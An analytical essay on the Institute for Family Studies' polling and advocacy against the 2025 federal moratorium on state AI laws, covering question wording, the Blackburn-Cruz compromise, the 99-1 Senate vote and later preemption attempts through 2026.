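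The headline, "Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium", was also broader than the sample, which included only people who had voted in 2024. In November, YouGov asked 14,928 adults a similar question, without mentioning a ten-year limit, in *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states* (2025). The five answers received 14, 20, 17, 19 and 30 percent. No two add up to more than half, so neither side probably had a majority among adults in general.

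### How the wording affected the answers

The IFS question was short and gave neither side's reasons, with no mention of children, China or the number of state bills. "Block" is perhaps a slightly negative word, but it fairly describes what the House had passed. It was less accurate for the Senate's draft, which by June 18 had made the moratorium a condition of broadband money. Toscano and Bailey explained that change in their article, but the people they polled had not heard about it.

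Many of those people had probably never heard of the moratorium. Toscano and Bailey wrote that Americans "were unaware" of the provision when the House passed it. The poll therefore mostly recorded first reactions, and more than a quarter of voters gave none.

Other organizations included arguments in their poll questions, which shifted the results. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), published on May 29, reports a survey of 1,022 voters conducted with the polling firm Echelon Insights. When asked about the provision itself, 59 percent of voters opposed it. Among Republicans, 50 percent were opposed and 31 percent were in favor. These figures are close to the institute's. But 81 percent of voters agreed with a statement that AI is exciting and risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". When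 another question mentioned that a ban could roll back protections for children, 70 percent said Congress should not prohibit state regulation. The 59 percent figure is the better measure of opinion on the moratorium, because few people would disagree with a statement against forcing states to sit on the sidelines.

TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, commissioned its own poll from Morning Consult, which questioned 2,065 registered voters on June 3 and 4. According to TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), 71 percent preferred "a single national development policy" to "50 individual states mandating their own", and 29 percent preferred the states, with no "not sure" option. Morning Consult then told respondents about more than 1,000 state bills, called the result a "fragmented system" and asked whether it would make China harder to beat. Only one question included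 an argument for state action, that federal regulation is too slow. When respondents were asked to make the original choice again, 76 percent wanted a national policy. TechNet got a similar result, 75 percent, in its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) that November.

TechNet's result is compatible with the institute's. TechNet found that 71 percent of voters preferred a national policy, and the institute found that 55 percent opposed blocking the states. If the two samples were comparable, at least 26 percent of voters held both views, because the two figures add up to 126. In the Echelon poll, 73 percent wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. TechNet's 71 percent also cannot count as support for the moratorium, because TechNet offered voters a national policy and the moratorium did not contain one.

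A fairer method is to give people good arguments from both sides. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports a survey that did this with 1,202 adults in July and August, after experts from each side had reviewed the material. Between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against regulating AI that makes important decisions about people convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation. Even so, 79 percent wanted such systems to pass a government test before use. The survey had no question on whether states or Washington should do the regulating, so it cannot settle the argument over preemption. But the results make it less likely that support for AI rules would collapse once voters heard the industry's case.

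IFS worded a question in its September poll less plainly than its June questions. It asked voters whether Congress should prioritize making chatbots safer for children or helping and subsidizing the AI industry, for instance through preemption. Voters chose child safety by 9 to 1. The question made them choose between two goals that many people would want to pursue together, and it combined preemption with subsidies, which are a separate policy.

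### How others used the institute's work

The Tech Oversight Project cited IFS in a list of reasons "why conservatives hate the proposed moratorium". It took one reason from the Newsweek article and another from the poll, which found that Trump voters opposed the moratorium by more than 20 points. That figure is accurate, with 44 percent opposed and 23 percent in favor, but the list left out the third of Trump voters who were unsure. Common Sense Media had already found Republican opposition in a larger sample, but IFS's standing on the right made its result harder for Republicans to dismiss as the work of their opponents.

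Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee also quoted the institute. Their *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* lists IFS third, alongside the Teamsters union, Public Citizen and an article by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The Democrats quoted the institute's claim that the moratorium would "sweep away" state laws against pornographic deepfakes, which was the weakest part of its legal case, and did not use the poll.

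The polling was still being cited after the vote. In an April 2026 memo, Public Citizen (2026) used the institute's November figures, along with figures from Common Sense Media, as evidence that Americans reject federal preemption.

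## The five-year compromise and the 99–1 vote

An amendment to remove the moratorium needed only a simple majority. If the 47 Democrats and independents voted together, they would need four of the 53 Republicans. With only three, the amendment would fail on a tie. Earlier on the night of the moratorium vote, a Democratic amendment to remove a private-school scholarship program also failed on a 50–50 tie, according to the Congressional Record.

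### The Republican opponents

Four Republican senators publicly opposed the moratorium from the start of the Senate debate, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law against imitating a person's voice or likeness without permission. Nashville's music industry had championed the law. Blackburn also worked on children's online safety and objected to blocking the states before Congress had passed protections of its own. Josh Hawley of Missouri, a longtime critic of large technology companies, was concerned about corporate power and workers.

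Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin objected on the grounds of state authority. Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025) quotes Paul as being "not much on the federal government telling the states what to do". Exemptions could not fully answer that objection, but Cruz could offer them to Blackburn, whose concerns were about particular kinds of law.

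Blackburn was already working with Democrats. On June 18 she and Cantwell held a press briefing with the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington State, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025). A week later, in a letter reported by the business news site PYMNTS (2025), Blackburn, Hawley and Paul asked the majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota, to drop the provision, but he left it in the bill.

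### What Blackburn and Cruz agreed

Blackburn and Cruz released a compromise on Sunday, June 29. It cut the moratorium from ten years to five and kept the link to the new $500 million fund. It also listed generally applicable laws that states could keep enforcing, such as those on deceptive practices, child online safety, CSAM and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But the exemption covered only laws that could address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

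The new text did fix one mistake by replacing an "and" with "or." The "and" had seemed to require even a fraud statute to promote AI.

Blackburn said in a statement quoted by PYMNTS that she was pleased Cruz had agreed to exempt laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals". Cruz told CFO Dive that the pause could be a victory for entrepreneurs, small businesses and "Little Tech" (young technology companies). He later told the Senate that the deal protected children and artists and that President Trump had called it "a terrific agreement".

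The R Street Institute gave the compromise a fuller legal defense. It argued that the new text only named some of the laws that were already exempt, and that the words about burden would not undo the exemption. It expected the opposite problem, that states would disguise AI regulations as general laws.

### The June 30 letter and the ELVIS Act

The next day, a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025), including IFS, told senators that the exemption might not protect the laws it named. The coalition wrote that many of those laws responded to problems that algorithms and AI had created, so "they burden AI systems by design". A state would therefore struggle to show that such a law did not burden AI disproportionately.

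Bullock and Arnold had published much the same argument the evening before. Supporters could answer that the burden test applied only to the last item in the list of exempt laws, "a body of common law". Bullock and Arnold thought this reading unlikely because a comma separates the test from the list, which suggests that the test applies to every item. They added that common law is general by nature and would rarely single out AI, so a test limited to it would have little purpose.

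The ELVIS Act, the law Blackburn most wanted to save, is a good test case. It allows artists to sue anyone who publishes an imitation of their voice without permission, whether made by a computer or a human impressionist. They can also sue a company that supplies a tool whose main purpose is to make such imitations, a rule that mostly affects AI companies. Bullock and Arnold concluded that the act as a whole would most likely lose its protection.

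A judge could have avoided that result by treating a burden as disproportionate only if it goes beyond what the law's purpose requires. The compromise refers to burdens in connection with what a law needs to "reasonably effectuate" its broader purposes. The purpose of the ELVIS Act is to stop unauthorized imitation, which is hard to do without restricting the software that produces it. Judges also try not to read an exemption so narrowly that it excludes the laws it lists.

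The signatories were therefore too confident when they wrote that laws of this kind "fall outside" the exemption. Their prediction of lawsuits was better supported. If companies could enforce the moratorium themselves, as Bullock and Arnold believed, Tennessee might have spent much of the five years defending the ELVIS Act in court. The signatories also wrote that states would have to prove that their laws passed the test. The text contains no such requirement, and a company that claims federal law preempts a state law normally has to prove it.

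The compromise would have protected only some of the laws that IFS had said were in danger. The moratorium would still have blocked Utah's law on mental health chatbots, which is not specifically about children. A companion chatbot law written for minors might have counted as a law on child online safety, but it would have had to pass the burden test. A CSAM statute that does not single out AI would probably have survived.

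Cantwell thought the compromise could also block lawsuits under ordinary state law. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, she cited a case in which dozens of state attorneys general accuse Meta of designing its platforms to addict teenagers. Meta could have argued that the case placed an undue burden on the automated systems that choose what users see. The labor federation AFL-CIO objected that the compromise applied the burden test even to common law, such as negligence law. In a letter to senators, its director of government affairs, Calemine (2025), called the text "dangerously worse than the original version" in this respect.

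The June 30 signatories also warned that temporary moratoria tend to become permanent, though they gave no example. The Internet Tax Freedom Act would have been a good one, because Congress passed it in 1998 as a three-year measure, kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016. The signatories wrote that the compromise threatened safeguards "in all fifty states", yet predicted that many states with AI laws would refuse the money and keep those laws. Both statements could be true only if states could not really refuse, as Cantwell believed. The letter was evidently written in haste, since it still refers to states being bound "for a decade".

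By signing, IFS opposed a text that Blackburn had negotiated. Toscano did not mention that negotiation when he praised Blackburn and Hawley to Bullivant after the vote. He said both had come under "incredible pressure to switch their votes" but "stayed true", and called them the foundation of the 99 votes. His praise fits Blackburn's final decision better than her overall conduct, since she had accepted a five-year moratorium and then given it up in less than a day.

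### The night of June 30

Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed an amendment on Monday, June 30, to remove the moratorium entirely. In a letter by its lawyer Venzke (2025), the American Civil Liberties Union asked senators to support the amendment and warned that it would count their votes when rating them.

Blackburn withdrew from the deal that evening. The objections had centered on the "undue or disproportionate burden" clause, according to Axios (2025). *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) includes a statement in which Blackburn said the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She thought it could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives".

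She and Cantwell then proposed a three-word amendment, "Strike section 40012". Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) also names Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, as sponsors. The Congressional Record (2025) shows that Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, added her name too.

The Senate reached the moratorium after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, during a long series of votes on the budget bill. Cruz presented the compromise and immediately withdrew it. He said it would have "passed easily", but "the other side backed out" a couple of hours earlier. He blamed "outside interests" and listed opponents of the moratorium, including China, California's governor Gavin Newsom, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten and "radical leftwing groups". Brown and O'Brien (2025) noted in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints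 from states* that Cruz left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who also opposed it.

Cruz suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. He said many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Blackburn thanked him for his work but agreed that there had been "problems with the language". She said the Senate had "proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology", and named bills on AI and online privacy that it had failed to pass. She said the states were the ones protecting children and performers.

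Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, and the amendment passed 99 to 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium. He opposed the budget bill as a whole and did not speak in the short debate on the amendment.

### Why 99 votes overstate the opposition

Cruz voted to remove the moratorium even though he had written the Senate version. Once Blackburn had left the deal, the amendment to remove it was almost certain to pass. Republicans who liked the moratorium could not save it by voting no, and would have publicly opposed their own governors by doing so. The amendment also removed the ten-year version, so senators who preferred the five-year compromise could vote for the amendment without changing position.

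The result might have been close a day earlier. Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, said after the vote that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived". If Blackburn had kept to the deal, and Hawley, Paul and Johnson had been the only Republicans to join the Democrats against it, opponents would have had 50 votes, one short of the 51 needed to remove the moratorium. Collins or Murkowski could have supplied the missing vote, since both sponsored the final amendment, but it is unclear whether either would have opposed a compromise that Blackburn supported.

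This makes Cruz's word "easily" doubtful, though he may have been right that the deal would have passed. The deal would then have gone to the House, which had approved the bill by one vote in May. According to Andrews, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, was among the members who said they would not vote for the final bill if it included the moratorium. The 99–1 vote shows that almost no senator would defend the moratorium once it was losing, but not how many would have accepted a milder one.

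### How much influence did IFS have?

Republican governors were probably the strongest influence on Republican senators. Seventeen of them wrote to Thune and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, on June 27, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025). Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary, led the letter. The governors supported the rest of the bill and Trump's goal of American dominance in AI, but objected to a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens". Of the 53 Republican senators, 32 represented these governors' states, including Thune, Blackburn and Hawley.

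Other state officials had made the same case. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* reports on an open letter signed by 260 state legislators, 130 of them Republicans. Cantwell counted 40 attorneys general among the opponents, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Blackburn put the number at 37.

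Other conservative groups were also involved, including the Heritage Foundation, which was much larger and better known than IFS. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and his circle campaigned against the moratorium among the president's supporters.

Blackburn had negotiated the compromise partly for artists, but songwriters rejected it along with every other version. In a statement collected by the Senate Commerce Committee, they said that any moratorium would weaken protections for creators. Several musicians' groups signed the June 30 letter. Common Sense Media also opposed the new text and complained that the senators had drafted it "without our input", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Blackburn had presented the deal as protection for children and creators, so she had little reason left to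 support it after groups representing both turned it down.

In explaining her decision, Blackburn mainly cited elected officials. On the Senate floor she mentioned governors, state legislators, attorneys general and members of the House. A week later, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (Blackburn, 2025), she again cited the governors and attorneys general and did not mention IFS or any other advocacy group. This is weak evidence, because politicians like to credit other politicians. But the timing also suggests that IFS had a limited role. Blackburn and Paul were already opposed by June 12, before IFS published its Newsweek article or its poll, and Bullock and Arnold had made the central argument of the June 30 letter before it appeared.

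IFS probably helped by giving Republicans a conservative, pro-family case against the moratorium, backed by a poll of Trump voters. This may have made it easier for wavering senators to oppose a provision their own party had written. But even without IFS, the governors, the music industry and the children's groups would have pressured Blackburn, and the moratorium would most likely have failed.

### Later attempts at preemption

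Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025 through the annual defense bill. House members objected in a letter that the Senate had already rejected the idea 99–1 (Matsui, 2025). IFS opposed the attempt with another poll, and Congress left preemption out of the final bill.

On December 11, Trump bypassed Congress and signed an executive order against state AI laws, with Cruz at his side. A president cannot cancel state laws himself, so the order relies on lawsuits and the threat of lost funding. The attorney general must set up a task force to challenge any state AI law that is more than "minimally burdensome", and states with AI laws could lose some of their broadband grants, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. IFS had led a letter asking Trump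 not to sign the order.

In a March 2026 policy framework, the White House urged Congress to preempt state AI laws that conflicted with the framework's approach and to pass federal protections for children. The same month, parents, technologists and conservative policy leaders launched the Alliance for a Better Future, which campaigns for AI safeguards. IFS has a seat on the alliance's policy council and announced the launch in *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026). The alliance began with a video of parents who had testified to Congress about chatbots harming their children, and with polling of Republican primary voters.

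In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a narrower proposal, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Because it is limited to development, states could still be free to regulate how chatbots interact with children, depending on how courts interpret "development." Leading members of both parties sharply criticized the draft.

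Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft bill that would combine preemption of state AI laws with federal rules. It would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

By mid-June 2026 there was no sign that the administration had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money under the executive order, and state legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before. As of early December, Congress had not passed any of the preemption proposals, and states could still enforce their AI laws.
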